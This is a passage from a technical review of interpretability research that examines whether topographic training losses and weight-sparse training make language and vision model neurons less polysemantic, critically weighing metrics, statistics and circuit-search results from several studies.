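If half the values are 1 and the other half are −1, Moran's I is the share of neighbouring pairs that agree minus the share that disagree. In a row of eight units with four 1s followed by four −1s, six of the seven neighbouring pairs agree, so I = 6/7 − 1/7 = 0.71. If the values alternate, I = −1. A random arrangement gives a value near 0.

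The researchers looked for clusters of units that respond more strongly to either nouns or verbs by running words from a brain-imaging study through the models. For each unit, they calculated a t-value, which is the difference between its average activations on verbs and nouns divided by the uncertainty of that difference. They then applied Moran's I to the map of t-values.

They also simulated functional MRI (fMRI), which measures brain activity through changes in blood flow. Each point in an fMRI image combines the activity of many neurons, so they averaged every unit's activation with those of its neighbours before calculating the t-values. The table includes Topoformer-BERT, which they tested on the same words:

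| Model | Moran's I | Moran's I after simulated fMRI |
|---|---|---|
| TopoLM | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Control without the spatial loss | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Topoformer-BERT | 0.66 | 0.85 |

The human fMRI data had a value of 0.96. Smoothing in the simulated fMRI step brings TopoLM closer to this value, but it also raises the control's value to 0.60, which is higher than TopoLM's value without smoothing. The values without smoothing are therefore better evidence of what the spatial loss did to the units.

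Topoformer-BERT has the highest values in the table, yet only 10.61% of its units differed significantly between nouns and verbs. With words from a second brain study, none did, although Moran's I was still at least 0.60. A smooth map can therefore consist mostly of differences that are indistinguishable from chance. Two units with strongly correlated activations tend to have similar t-values in almost any comparison. When Rathi and colleagues counted only connected groups of significant units on the first set of words, Moran's I was 0.52 for TopoLM and −0.51 for Topoformer-BERT.

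This doesn't show that a spatial loss is better than local connections, because Topoformer-BERT was also trained on less text, has one attention head per layer and lacks topography in its MLP layers. The test may also have put it at a disadvantage, since attention mainly relates tokens to each other and the test items were only one or two words long. Topoformer-BERT did show clusters of units that preferred sentences when Rathi and colleagues compared whole sentences with strings of made-up words.

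The second brain study provides a more specific test of TopoLM. It found that responses to nouns and verbs differed for concrete words, such as "goose" and "knit", but not for abstract ones, such as "clue" and "heal". Moran's I for TopoLM's noun–verb map was 0.80 with concrete words and 0.23 with abstract ones, compared with 0.11 and 0.12 for the control. General smoothness can't easily explain TopoLM's result, because it should produce clusters with both kinds of words, as it did in Topoformer-BERT.

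TopoLM matched the brain less well in another test. Human language areas respond more strongly to sentences than to the same kinds of words in scrambled order, but neither TopoLM's language-selective clusters nor the control showed this difference. Rathi and colleagues therefore attribute the mismatch to the transformer rather than the topography.

Binhuraib and colleagues tested Topoformer-BERT with eight sets of 76 sentences, each comparing two kinds of sentence. The maps were clearest for differences in meaning, such as animate versus inanimate subjects or concrete versus abstract content. They were weak for grammatical errors that changed a single word. A classifier could distinguish the categories about as well using activations from a non-topographic control model, which suggests that both models contained similar information but arranged it differently.

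To test how far back in the text words affect a neuron's response in the TopoNets, Deb and colleagues swapped words at different distances and measured how much the response changed. In GPT-Neo-125M, some clusters of neurons depended on only a few recent words, others on longer stretches, and a third type fitted neither description. Recordings from human language areas also show neurons with different time spans, although the match between model and brain is still loose.

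### Fewer dimensions and easier compression

Making neighbours alike should reduce the number of independent ways in which a layer's activity varies. Deb and colleagues measured this with effective dimensionality:

D = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix, which are the variances along the principal components. Two uncorrelated neurons, each with a variance of 1, have eigenvalues of 1 and 1, so D = 4/2 = 2. If their correlation is 0.8, the eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2, and D = 4/3.28 = 1.22.

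Across the language models, effective dimensionality fell as the maps became smoother, with a correlation of −0.96, but it had no significant correlation with scores on a grammar test. Deb and colleagues conclude that topography, rather than worse performance, causes the reduction. In the GPT-Neo models, however, effective dimensionality rose between the baseline and τ = 1 before falling from τ = 5 onwards.

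A low effective dimensionality also doesn't mean that a layer represents few features. Suppose one direction has a variance of 100 and 1,000 others have a variance of 0.1 each. Then D = 200²/10,010 ≈ 4, although activity varies along 1,001 directions.

The researchers tested two kinds of compression. In the first, they set up to 80% of the weights to zero, starting with the smallest. The TopoNets lost less performance than the baseline, and the researchers infer that the TopoNets' weights are sparser. Redundancy could also explain the smaller loss, because a neuron's neighbours respond to similar directions and can partly make up for its lost weights.

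The second test reduced the number of weights directly. The researchers shrank the sheet of neurons, calculated activations for the smaller sheet and enlarged them to the original size. Removing 80% of the weights in the topographic layers reduced GPT-Neo-125M from 125.6 million to 102.3 million parameters, or by 19%. Models with strong topography kept most of their performance. Among the NanoGPT models, the one with τ = 50 did much better after compression than the baseline or those with weaker topography.

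This result is useful for compression, but it follows closely from the training objective. TopoLoss rewards weights that barely change when the sheet is shrunk and expanded again, and the compression test applies the same operation. The test shows that neighbouring neurons are largely interchangeable, but it doesn't measure how many features each group of neighbours responds to.

### What topography costs

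Rathi and colleagues compared TopoLM with its control on three public benchmarks as well as the next-token loss. BLiMP tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. GLUE combines language-understanding tasks for which researchers first fine-tune the model. Brain-Score measures how well a model's activations predict human brain activity. For Topoformer, the comparisons are with models that have a single attention head and no spatial constraints:

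| Model | Measure | With topography | Without topography |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopoLM | Next-token loss (lower is better) | 3.075 | 2.966 |
| TopoLM | BLiMP | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| TopoLM | GLUE | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| TopoLM | Brain-Score | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| One-layer Topoformer | Accuracy on film reviews | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Topoformer-BERT | GLUE, out of 100 | 75.3 | 76.9 |

Rathi and colleagues describe the drop in performance as virtually nothing, which understates the difference in the first two rows. TopoLM's next-token loss is 0.109 higher than the control's, so it gives the correct next token about 10% less probability (geometric mean). That is a substantial difference for a language model of this size. TopoLM scores higher on GLUE, and the researchers suggest that the spatial loss, which they also used during fine-tuning, reduced overfitting.

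In the one-layer Topoformer, pooling the queries reduced accuracy from 0.83 to 0.81, and adding the local output connections reduced it to 0.75. Larger query pools lowered accuracy, probably because they averaged away information, but the range of the output connections made no measurable difference. Having only one attention head also lowers Topoformer-BERT's performance, since a version with several heads and no topography scored 78.1 on GLUE.

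The GPT-Neo TopoNets scored about as well as their baseline on BLiMP. The NanoGPT versions scored slightly lower, and the gap tended to grow with τ. The gap did not seem to widen when training increased from 1 billion to 10 billion tokens, but these runs are too small to show what would happen in a modern model. Deb and colleagues expect a trade-off at high τ, where the map becomes too rigid for the model to learn useful representations.

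### A single sheet for a larger model

In June 2026, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues, a group that includes several of TopoLM's creators, extended the method to a model with about 3 billion parameters. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* describes their model, Topo-Omni, which they built from Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, an existing model that processes text, images and sound. Topo-Omni places the layers for vision, sound and language side by side on one continuous sheet, whereas TopoLM has a separate map for each layer.

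After each layer, a square matrix W maps the activation vector h to positions on the sheet, and its pseudo-inverse W⁺ maps the result back:

s = Wh

h = W⁺s

W starts close to the identity matrix, so the model initially behaves almost as before. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 4,364 videos with a spatial loss like TopoLM's. They used captions written by the original model as training targets to preserve the model's abilities.

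Topo-Omni developed separate clusters for faces, scenes, speech and other categories that brain researchers study. Its language layers had clusters that responded more to sentences than to made-up words, more to arithmetic than to stories, and more to questions about other people's beliefs than to questions about outdated photographs. The first difference was strong, at 1.39 standard deviations, but the last was only 0.15.

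The researchers tested some of the visual clusters by intervention. When they suppressed the most face-selective 10% of units in the vision layers, the model lost almost all ability to identify faces, but still recognised bodies, scenes and objects about as well as before. Pushing 15% of the face-selective units in the opposite direction made it report faces in nearly all images. These interventions are stronger evidence than a map of t-values because they show that the units affect the model's answers. But they test groups of units, and AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that similar interventions work in models without topography. The advantage of topography is that the units form a compact patch.

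On OmniBench, a test that combines images, sound and text, Topo-Omni answered 43.8% of questions correctly. A version fine-tuned without the spatial loss scored 43.7% and the original model 43.4%, and none of the differences was significant. The design helps explain why the spatial loss didn't measurably reduce accuracy. If W is invertible, W⁺ undoes it exactly, so the model can have a topographic sheet and still compute the same function.

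For the same reason, the sheet reveals little about the MLP neurons. Its units are combinations of residual stream coordinates, so training could in principle satisfy the spatial loss by changing only the matrices W, and every MLP neuron would still respond to the same text as before.

### The claims about interpretability

Deb and colleagues conclude that topography can make AI models more interpretable as well as more efficient. Their compression tests support the efficiency claim. To support the interpretability claim, they map what the units respond to most strongly, but they don't test whether a person can explain single neurons or circuits more easily. Rathi and colleagues describe TopoLM's clusters as semantically interpretable, but their main aim was to explain how the brain is organised. None of the three language-model studies reports testing whether individual neurons became more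 monosemantic.

A preference map can't replace such a test because, like a sparse probe, it doesn't show what a unit responds to outside the test set. A statistically significant preference can also be very small. Suppose a unit's average activation is 5.2 on verbs and 5.0 on nouns, with a standard deviation of 0.5 and 200 examples of each. The t-value is then 0.2/√(2 × 0.5²/200) = 4, which is highly significant, although the unit is almost equally active on both.

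Binhuraib and colleagues found this kind of overlap in Topoformer-BERT. Sentences about animate and inanimate things produced nearly the same average pattern of activity, and the preferences in the map were small deviations from that pattern. Non-topographic models had the same overlap. The researchers say polysemanticity remains a problem in their model and suggest combining topography with methods that extract monosemantic features.

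A map also doesn't show by itself that training changed what the units represent. Deb and colleagues mention earlier methods that rearrange the units of a trained vision model so that similar ones are neighbours, which produces a map without changing the model's representations.

Training with TopoLM's loss or TopoLoss changes the units, but neither loss contains a term that favours one feature per neuron. Two adjacent neurons that both respond to citations and Korean text are as similar as two that both respond only to Korean. Cleaner neurons could still emerge, but *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (Ranka, Pandere and D'souza, 2026) tested a related loss in vision transformers and found no gain in monosemanticity.

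## Does spatial structure make single neurons less polysemantic?

Training can make neighbouring neurons alike in two ways. It can place neurons with similar responses next to each other, which leaves each one as polysemantic as before, or it can change what the neurons respond to. The second could make each neuron less polysemantic or more so. The only direct test, by Ranka and colleagues, found almost no change in single units, but it used a vision model and did not examine MLP neurons.

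### What the loss favours

Ranka and colleagues place units on a grid and add a simple penalty to the training loss:

α Σ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²

The sum covers all pairs of adjacent units, wᵢ is the weight vector of unit i, and α sets the strength. The argument below is an inference from this formula, not a published result.

Suppose that four neurons in a row read two features, "French" and "quotation". A neuron with the weights (1, 0) responds only to French, and one with the weights (0, 1) responds only to quotations. Different arrangements then have these penalties, with α = 1:

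| Weights of the four neurons, in order | Penalty | Neurons that mix the features |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) | 6 | None |
| (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 1) | 2 | None |
| (1, 0), (0.67, 0.33), (0.33, 0.67), (0, 1) | 0.67 | The middle two |
| (0.71, 0.71) for all four | 0 | All four |

Sorting the neurons reduces the penalty from 6 to 2 without changing any neuron's weights. Gradient descent doesn't swap neurons, but neurons with random starting weights can develop into the sorted arrangement. A clear map can therefore appear even if no neuron is more selective than it would be in an ordinary network.

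Mixing the features reduces the penalty further. Because the penalty squares each difference, replacing one large difference with three equal steps divides the penalty by three. The two middle neurons then respond to both features. The layer still has one neuron for each feature alone, so the task loss may do little to undo the mixing. When all four neurons are the same, the penalty is zero, but the layer can no longer distinguish French from quotations, which only the task loss penalizes. For example, four neurons with the weights (1, 0) would have zero penalty and be perfectly monosemantic, but the layer would not respond to quotations.

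The penalty also doesn't align features with neurons. It depends only on the distances between weight vectors, which stay the same if all the vectors rotate together. Rotating the sorted arrangement by 45 degrees gives two neurons with the weights (0.71, 0.71) and two with (−0.71, 0.71). All four now respond to both features, and the penalty is still 2, whereas an L1 penalty would rise.

Making neighbouring neurons alike may increase the overlap between features. Deb and colleagues found a lower effective dimensionality in strongly topographic models. In the networks that Ranka and colleagues trained, the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance fell from 167 to 142. If a fixed number of feature directions fill a space evenly, their average squared overlap is about one divided by the number of dimensions, so this fall would increase the overlap by about 17%. The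 estimate is rough because weak features may lie outside these components and the network may represent fewer features.

Other spatial losses rule out some of these arrangements. TopoLM's loss wouldn't favour four identical neurons, because it also requires distant units to be less alike than close ones. *Beyond topography* (2025), a study of convolutional image networks, calls this a global constraint and compares two local alternatives, which make only adjacent units similar, either in their activations or in their incoming weights. A gradual change from one feature to the next can satisfy both global and local constraints, so neither kind requires each neuron to represent a single feature.

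A loss can also reward monosemantic units directly. *MonoLoss* (2026) does this for sparse autoencoders trained on the activations of image models, by rewarding a latent when the images that activate it have similar content. This raised the monosemanticity score of most latents. It also raised class purity, the share of a latent's activating images that belong to their most common class, for every combination of image model and autoencoder in the study. Class purity is the more independent check, since the loss directly rewards the monosemanticity score. Because the method changes latents, the results don't show whether a similar loss could make a model's own neurons less polysemantic without reducing performance.

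### A direct test in a vision transformer

Ranka and colleagues trained ViT-S, a small vision transformer with 12 layers, on ImageNet-100, which has about 127,000 training photographs in 100 classes. A vision transformer divides an image into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. The researchers trained three networks from different random seeds at each α value (0, 0.1 and 1).

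They expected the penalty to make single units more selective, to reduce the number of SAE latents needed to describe the activations, and to give groups of units a stronger effect on the predicted class. The table shows averages over the three seeds:

| Measure | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monosemanticity score of single units | 0.234 | 0.235 | 0.236 |
| Effect of selected units relative to random ones | 1.68 | 2.27 | 2.79 |
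| Average distance between selected units | 10.60 | 10.53 | 9.95 |
| Active SAE latents per token (L0), as reported | 1,274 | 1,306 | 1,134 |
| Principal components for 95% of the variance | 167 | 158 | 142 |
| Accuracy on validation images | 61.2% | 61.4% | 59.6% |

The penalty in this experiment acts on the matrix that combines the outputs of the attention heads and writes the result to the residual stream. Each row of this matrix produces one of 384 output coordinates. The researchers call these coordinates neurons, although they are not MLP neurons, and arrange them on a 16 × 24 sheet.

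This limits what the experiment can show about polysemantic neurons. The architecture doesn't make these coordinates a privileged basis, so there is little reason to expect a feature to have its own coordinate, and the penalty doesn't change that. A spatial loss on the input weights of MLP neurons might have a different effect, because the nonlinearity there already favours some alignment between features and neurons.

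Ranka and colleagues call their penalty TopoLoss, but it differs from the loss that Deb and colleagues introduced under that name. Ranka and colleagues penalize squared differences between weights, so halving every weight would cut their penalty to a quarter. The original loss uses cosine similarity, which doesn't depend on the size of the weights. In this experiment, the weights didn't shrink, and their typical size grew by 27% at α = 1. Deb and colleagues also applied their loss to different matrices, including the last MLP module of each layer in a vision transformer and the input weights of MLP neurons in language models. The null result therefore doesn't test the TopoNets themselves.

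### How to read the monosemanticity score

The score measures how unevenly a unit's activity is distributed over the 100 image classes. If class c accounts for a share p_c of the unit's activity, the entropy and the score are

H = −Σ p_c log p_c

M = (H_max − H) / H_max

where H_max = log 100 is the entropy of a unit that is equally active on all classes. Such a unit scores 0, and a unit that is active on only one class scores 1. If a unit is equally active on ten classes and inactive on the rest, its score is 1 − log 10 / log 100 = 0.5.

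Without the penalty, the average score was 0.234, which is what a unit would score if its activity were spread evenly over about 34 classes. With α = 1, the average was 0.236, which also corresponds to about 34 classes. Based on the variation between seeds, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference is −0.002 to 0.006. Even an increase of 0.006 would lower the equivalent number of classes by only about one, so the experiment can rule out a large average gain on this measure despite having only three seeds per setting.

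The share of units with a score above 0.5 rose from 0.26% to 0.52% and then 0.78%. These percentages correspond to one, two and three of 384 units, which are too few to establish a trend.

A more serious problem is that the score doesn't measure the number of unrelated features. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* describes a neuron in the image classifier ResNet50 that responds to both hedge mazes and toy terriers. If these were two of the 100 classes, and the neuron were equally active on both and inactive on everything else, it would score 0.85 and count as highly monosemantic. A neuron that responded only to fur, equally on 30 classes of animals, would score 0.26. A loss that replaced neurons for unrelated pairs of classes with neurons that each respond to one texture would therefore lower the average score.

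Ranka and colleagues acknowledge that image classes may be too coarse to reveal features such as textures and parts. They propose repeating the test with a score based on image embeddings, which are vectors another model uses to represent an image's content. This score would measure the similarity between images that activate a unit, so it wouldn't require a list of classes.

*Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) instead groups the image patches that most activate a unit. In one example, the patches form two visually distinct clusters, containing about 54% and 44% of them. Another unit responds consistently to dog faces. This method would detect that the neuron for mazes and terriers is polysemantic, and it wouldn't penalise a neuron for appearing in many classes. But it misses weaker responses because it examines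 only the strongest activations.

The entropy score is also incompletely defined, because the output coordinates can be negative and the paper's definition doesn't include a rule for converting negative activations into shares of a total. Some ways of handling negative values would give different scores to two units with the same responses but opposite signs, even though the units are equally polysemantic.

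### Do the groups become more important?

The patching results look more encouraging. For each of 20 classes, Ranka and colleagues selected the 16 units most active on that class. They then patched these units' activity on an image from that class into a run on an image from another class. The ratio in the table is the absolute change in the network's score (logit) for the class, divided by the change from patching 16 random units.

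Without the penalty, the ratio was 1.68, because units that respond strongly to a class tend to matter more for predicting it than random units do. With α = 1, the ratio rose to 2.79, a 66% increase. The researchers conclude that the penalty concentrates causal influence in spatially local structures.

The statistical evidence for the increase depends on what counts as an independent observation. Treating the 20 classes and three seeds as 60 observations gives p < 0.0001. But all 20 classes in one run use the same trained network, so the 60 observations aren't independent. Comparing the averages for the three seeds gives p = 0.082. The ratios for the three networks with α = 1 were 2.53, 2.89 and 2.97, all well above the baseline average, so the effect may well be real, but more training runs would be needed to establish it.

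The evidence that the important units form local clusters is much weaker. The researchers selected units by their activity and only afterwards measured how far apart they were on the sheet. At α = 1, the average distance between two selected units was 9.95 steps, 6.1% less than without the penalty. Sixteen random units would be 10.62 steps apart on average, and 16 units in a compact 4 × 4 block would be 2.14 steps apart. The selected units were therefore scattered over most of the sheet.

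At α = 0.1, the patching ratio had already risen to 2.27, but the selected units were not significantly closer together than before (a difference of 0.7%, p = 0.66). Something other than spatial concentration must explain at least that part of the increase. One could test the effect of location by patching whole neighbourhoods on the sheet and comparing the results with those from patching equally active but scattered units.

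A higher ratio could also mean that the selected units have more effect or that the random ones have less, and the paper doesn't give the separate baseline values needed to distinguish these cases. Since the ratio uses absolute changes, a patch that lowers the class's score counts as much as one that raises it by the same amount. To show that the units are sufficient for a prediction, the paper would need evidence that the patch makes the network choose the class, or at least moves it toward that choice.

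The effect did not carry over to a smaller network. Ranka and colleagues also trained TinyViT, which has four layers and a width of 128, using one seed for each setting:

| α | Monosemanticity score | Effect relative to random units | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.253 | 1.19 | 47.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.260 | 1.42 | 46.2% |
| 0.38 | 0.262 | 1.11 | 47.0% |
| 1 | 0.249 | 1.12 | 45.7% |

The weights of the ordinary TinyViT were about 1.6 times as large as those of ViT-S. Since the penalty squares the weights, the researchers estimated that α = 0.38 in TinyViT would be about as strong as α = 1 in ViT-S. The patching ratio at that setting was slightly lower than without any penalty. The researchers suggest that a network may need more layers for the effect to appear, but TinyViT also differs from ViT-S in width, accuracy and training time. With one seed per setting, the differences in the table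 could also be random variation.

### What the sparse autoencoder measured

At α = 1, the SAEs' reported L0, the number of active latents per token, fell by 11%, from 1,274 to 1,134. The share of dead latents rose from 0.2% to 3.8%. Ranka and colleagues interpret this as a sign of reduced superposition, but only a suggestive one, because the network also became less accurate.

The reported L0 is inconsistent with the description of the SAE. The paper describes a TopK SAE with 2,048 latents and k = 32, which can have at most 32 active latents per token. The reported values would mean 55% to 62% of the dictionary was active at once.

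An appendix describes another SAE, with 1,536 latents and an L1 penalty, whose L0 fell from 1,304 to 1,189. The main results may come from a similar SAE. Or the researchers may have counted latents before the TopK step, or counted every latent active anywhere in an image. The paper doesn't make clear what the 11% refers to.

If the L0 values in the appendix do count active latents per token, about 85% of the latents were active on an average token without the penalty and 77% at α = 1, so these SAEs weren't sparse. With so many active latents, each one is unlikely to represent a specific feature. The latents were much less selective than the original units. Their average monosemanticity score was only 0.021 without the penalty and 0.026 at α = 1, equivalent to activity spread evenly over about 90 of the 100 classes. The researchers count this as further evidence that monosemanticity did not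 change, but failing to find selective latents with such a dense SAE is weak evidence about whether the network has selective features.

Even a lower L0 would not necessarily mean less superposition. Activations that vary along fewer dimensions are easier to reconstruct, and the principal components show that the number of dimensions did fall. An SAE can also use fewer latents by reconstructing the activations less accurately. At α = 0.1, L0 rose slightly while the number of principal components fell. The researchers take this as evidence that the two measure different things, but the rise in L0 was not statistically significant (p = 0.054).

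The loss of accuracy makes the comparison harder still. The researchers fitted a line predicting L0 from accuracy alone across the nine networks, and it explained 72% of the variance. Two of the three networks with α = 1 had 54 and 37 fewer active latents than the line predicts, and the third had 21 more. The three averaged 23 fewer than predicted, compared with a total fall of 140. This gap could understate the effect of the penalty, because the line was fitted partly to those three networks. A comparison of networks with equal accuracy would be more informative, but the researchers leave that to future work.

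### Clearer groups of mixed neurons

Ranka and colleagues say their results differ because the monosemanticity score describes each unit separately, while patching tests what several units do together. A loss could therefore make a network's organisation clearer without making any unit more selective, and a score for single units would not show this improvement.

Placing related neurons together does not necessarily make each one less polysemantic. The neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found for "social security" were all polysemantic, but their combined activity identified the phrase. If training placed these neurons side by side, researchers could find and ablate them more easily, but each would still respond to unrelated phrases. The spatially embedded networks of Sheeran and colleagues had both modular connections and neurons that responded to several task variables.

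But such groups don't require a spatial loss. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) found them in six ordinary language models using 46 tasks. For each task, the researchers identified the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most and replaced their activations with those from an alternative input. Replacing the neurons for one language task reduced performance by 20.4% on other language tasks but by less than 0.5% on tasks in other domains. The pattern was similar in all six models. Finding a group of units with a specific effect in a topographic model therefore doesn't show that topography created the group.

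AlKhamissi and colleagues provide a better comparison, between Topo-Omni and the version they fine-tuned without the spatial loss. Both had groups of units that responded selectively to categories such as faces, speech and sentences, and these groups were similar in size and strength. The selective units formed large patches in Topo-Omni but were scattered over the sheet in the other version.

The researchers also compared the models' responses to ten kinds of stimuli with those of human brain regions. The average correlation was 0.51 with the spatial loss and 0.49 without it, and neither model was consistently closer to the brain. They conclude that the loss rearranged the responses across the sheet without distorting what the units were tuned to.

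This is what we would expect from the sorting argument, but the experiment started from a trained model, whose responses were already established. The training targets also came from that model, which made change even less likely. Training from scratch with a spatial loss might alter the units more. Selectivity for sentences or faces is also very broad, so a unit could keep it even if the narrower features it responds to changed.

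A compact patch is still easier to find and intervene on than scattered units, but grouping units into a patch doesn't separate the features within each unit. If a unit in a patch for faces also responds to clocks, suppressing the patch will affect both, and no one will notice the effect on clocks unless they test for it.

### No direct test in a language model

No published study seems to have tested whether a spatial loss makes the neurons of a language model less polysemantic. Ranka and colleagues list a language-model replication as future work. The model of AlKhamissi and colleagues comes closest because it includes a language module, but they measured broad selectivity in the units of the added sheet, not monosemanticity in MLP neurons. In their model, the spatial loss also changed clustering much less for language and reasoning than for vision and sound, probably because they tested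 language and reasoning with text but had trained the sheet on videos with sound.

The language TopoNets of Deb and colleagues would suit a direct test, because their loss acts on MLP neurons and they have baselines trained without it. Researchers could compare neurons in the TopoNets and the baselines over their full range of activations, and check whether changing a neuron affects only behaviour related to its apparent feature. An untrained network would be a useful control, since its neurons can score surprisingly well on automatic tests.

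Such a test would also have to count how many different features have a clean neuron. A spatial loss pushes neighbouring neurons to duplicate each other, so the average monosemanticity score could rise because many neurons respond to the same few features. A layer with 100 clean neurons for French and none for quotations would have a high average score but would not make it easier to find out how the model handles quotations.

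## Does removing most weights separate features better?

A spatial loss makes neighbouring neurons alike but doesn't limit how many features each one reads, and single units barely changed in the only direct test. Removing most of a network's weights constrains neurons more directly, because a neuron with few connections can read from and write to only a few places. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models in which nearly all weights are exactly zero.

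### Training with a budget of weights

The models resemble GPT-2 and are trained on Python code. At each training step, a standard algorithm updates all the weights, and the method then keeps the largest in each matrix by absolute value and sets the rest to zero. A weight at zero still receives updates, so it can replace another weight later. The number of nonzero weights (the weight L0) starts high and falls over roughly the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end.

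The limit applies throughout the model, including the token embeddings. Gao and colleagues added one dense part, a table that adjusts the score of each possible next token according to the current token, so that the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs of tokens. They also made the activations mildly sparse, keeping the largest quarter at each point in the model and setting the rest to zero.

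### Why few connections favour separate features

Suppose a model represents "inside a double-quoted string" and five neurons read this feature. If the feature has its own channel (a single coordinate of the residual stream), one weight can write it and five can read it, for a total of 6. If it is spread over ten channels, writing it to and reading it from all ten takes 10 + 50 = 60 weights. A dense model has those weights anyway, but in a sparse model the 54 extra weights would have to replace others that do something useful.

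Limiting the number of nonzero weights gives the residual stream a privileged basis, which it normally lacks. An L1 penalty, like the one in training with short connections, has a similar but weaker effect. Rotating a feature 45 degrees from one axis toward another doubles the number of nonzero weights but raises the L1 penalty by only 41%.

This argument doesn't explain why two unrelated features should have separate neurons. Two neurons that each read one channel and write to one channel need four weights in total. A single neuron that handles both features also needs four, and it writes to both outputs whenever either feature is active. Sharing saves a neuron but no weights. Because the budget counts only nonzero weights, researchers can widen the model to add neurons without using more of it. When Gao and colleagues did this, the models became more capable and easier to interpret.

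A model with few nonzero weights also has little room for interference weights between unrelated features. In the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the method's creators calls this its big advantage and says having to train a new model is a drawback.

### A circuit small enough to read

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations. In one task, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. A node can be a neuron, one coordinate of an attention head's query, key or value, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one residual stream channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

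The circuit begins in the first MLP layer, where two neurons process the opening quotation mark. One is positive for both kinds of mark and detects that a string has begun. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second neuron's signal as its value. At the end of the string, the head's query is a positive constant, so it attends to the opening mark and copies its type. The sign of the result determines whether the model favours a double mark (positive) or a single one (negative).

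Suppose the key is 1 on the opening mark and 0 on 19 other tokens, and the query is 5. The opening mark then receives e⁵/(e⁵ + 19) = 89% of the head's attention. If the value is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head outputs 0.89 or −0.89.

The two neurons and the head's key and value have 41 edges in total, of which this circuit uses 9. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could find such a circuit by following the weights, without using examples of the task. They are less optimistic about their other two circuits, whose parts have more connections.

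One of those circuits determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all earlier tokens, and a high average indicates a nested list. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause the model to close a nested list as if it were flat. The full model did make this error, and so did dense models of similar ability. This correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence for the explanation than a plausible description of the nodes.

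They also checked whether each node in the string-closing circuit has the same meaning in all training text, and found that only some are exactly monosemantic. In their clearest example, the attention head's output to one channel is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. These could still count as two features that share a channel with opposite signs, like the opposite pairs in the toy model. They would rarely interfere, because text is normally inside only one kind of string at a time.

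In circuits for harder tasks, concepts are often still spread over several nodes that also have other functions, although much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition among small groups of nodes may help the model, or that their models may be too narrow. These models have thousands of channels, while large SAEs have millions of latents.

### Are the circuits really 16 times smaller?

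To compare sparse and dense models, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task at a given loss. Their usual target was 0.15, which means giving the correct continuation a probability of about 86%. The search learned which nodes to keep and replaced the activity of each discarded node with that node's average over the training text. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar loss on ordinary text. Ablating the circuit while keeping everything else severely damaged task performance.

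Part of this difference comes from measuring size in edges. Suppose a circuit connects ten residual stream channels to ten neurons. In a dense model, all 100 weights between them are nonzero, so the circuit has 100 edges. If each neuron in the sparse model reads only one of these channels, the circuit has ten edges, even though the neurons might be just as polysemantic. Counting edges also makes dense models' circuits look larger because one of their features can occupy many residual stream channels. Arora and colleagues found that dense models have small circuits too when researchers count neurons instead.

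The 16-fold difference is therefore good evidence that the connections are simpler, but weaker evidence that individual neurons are more monosemantic. Gao and colleagues describe randomly chosen nodes as somewhat interpretable, but they don't report a systematic comparison of monosemanticity between sparse and dense models.

The search for circuits can also give misleading results. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the comparison with models trained on simple English stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, only some of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller.

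Drori then tested whether the circuits reflected what the full model does. In one task, the model had to continue a sentence about a named person with "he" or "she", and the search found a circuit of about ten nodes. Drori changed the required words to "is" after male names and "when" after female names, which makes no sense as a continuation. The search still found a circuit, with about 30 nodes and over 95% accuracy. The search had produced a behaviour that the full model was unlikely to have learned, just by choosing which nodes to remove.

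Some nodes also changed roles. One was negative on female names in the pruned circuit but positive on male names in the full model. In another task, the correct pronoun matched the first of two people, and all the examples used in the search paired a man with a woman. A circuit could therefore succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person. When both people had the same gender, the full model still gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many circuits almost always got it wrong.

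Drori set the removed activity to zero, which gave smaller circuits than replacing it with an average, as Gao and colleagues did. Averages might have given more faithful circuits, but the circuit for the simple pronoun task would have had about 100 nodes. Drori attributes the lack of faithfulness to the circuit search, not to sparse training. Drori's objection weakens the 16-fold figure more than it weakens the explanation of the string-closing circuit, which Gao and colleagues also checked with activation patching.

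### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights without choosing a task. They set one weight in an MLP layer to zero and measured how much the model's prediction changed at each token. A language model then read the text around the most affected tokens and wrote short Python functions to identify where the weight matters. The researchers generated 100 functions per weight and kept the best one.

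To test a function, they removed the weight everywhere except at the tokens the function selects, and calculated

recovery = (L_removed − L_restored) / (L_removed − L_normal)

Here L_normal is the model's usual loss, L_removed is the loss without the weight, and L_restored is the loss with the weight restored only at the tokens the function selects. The inverse score uses the same formula but restores the weight only at the other tokens.

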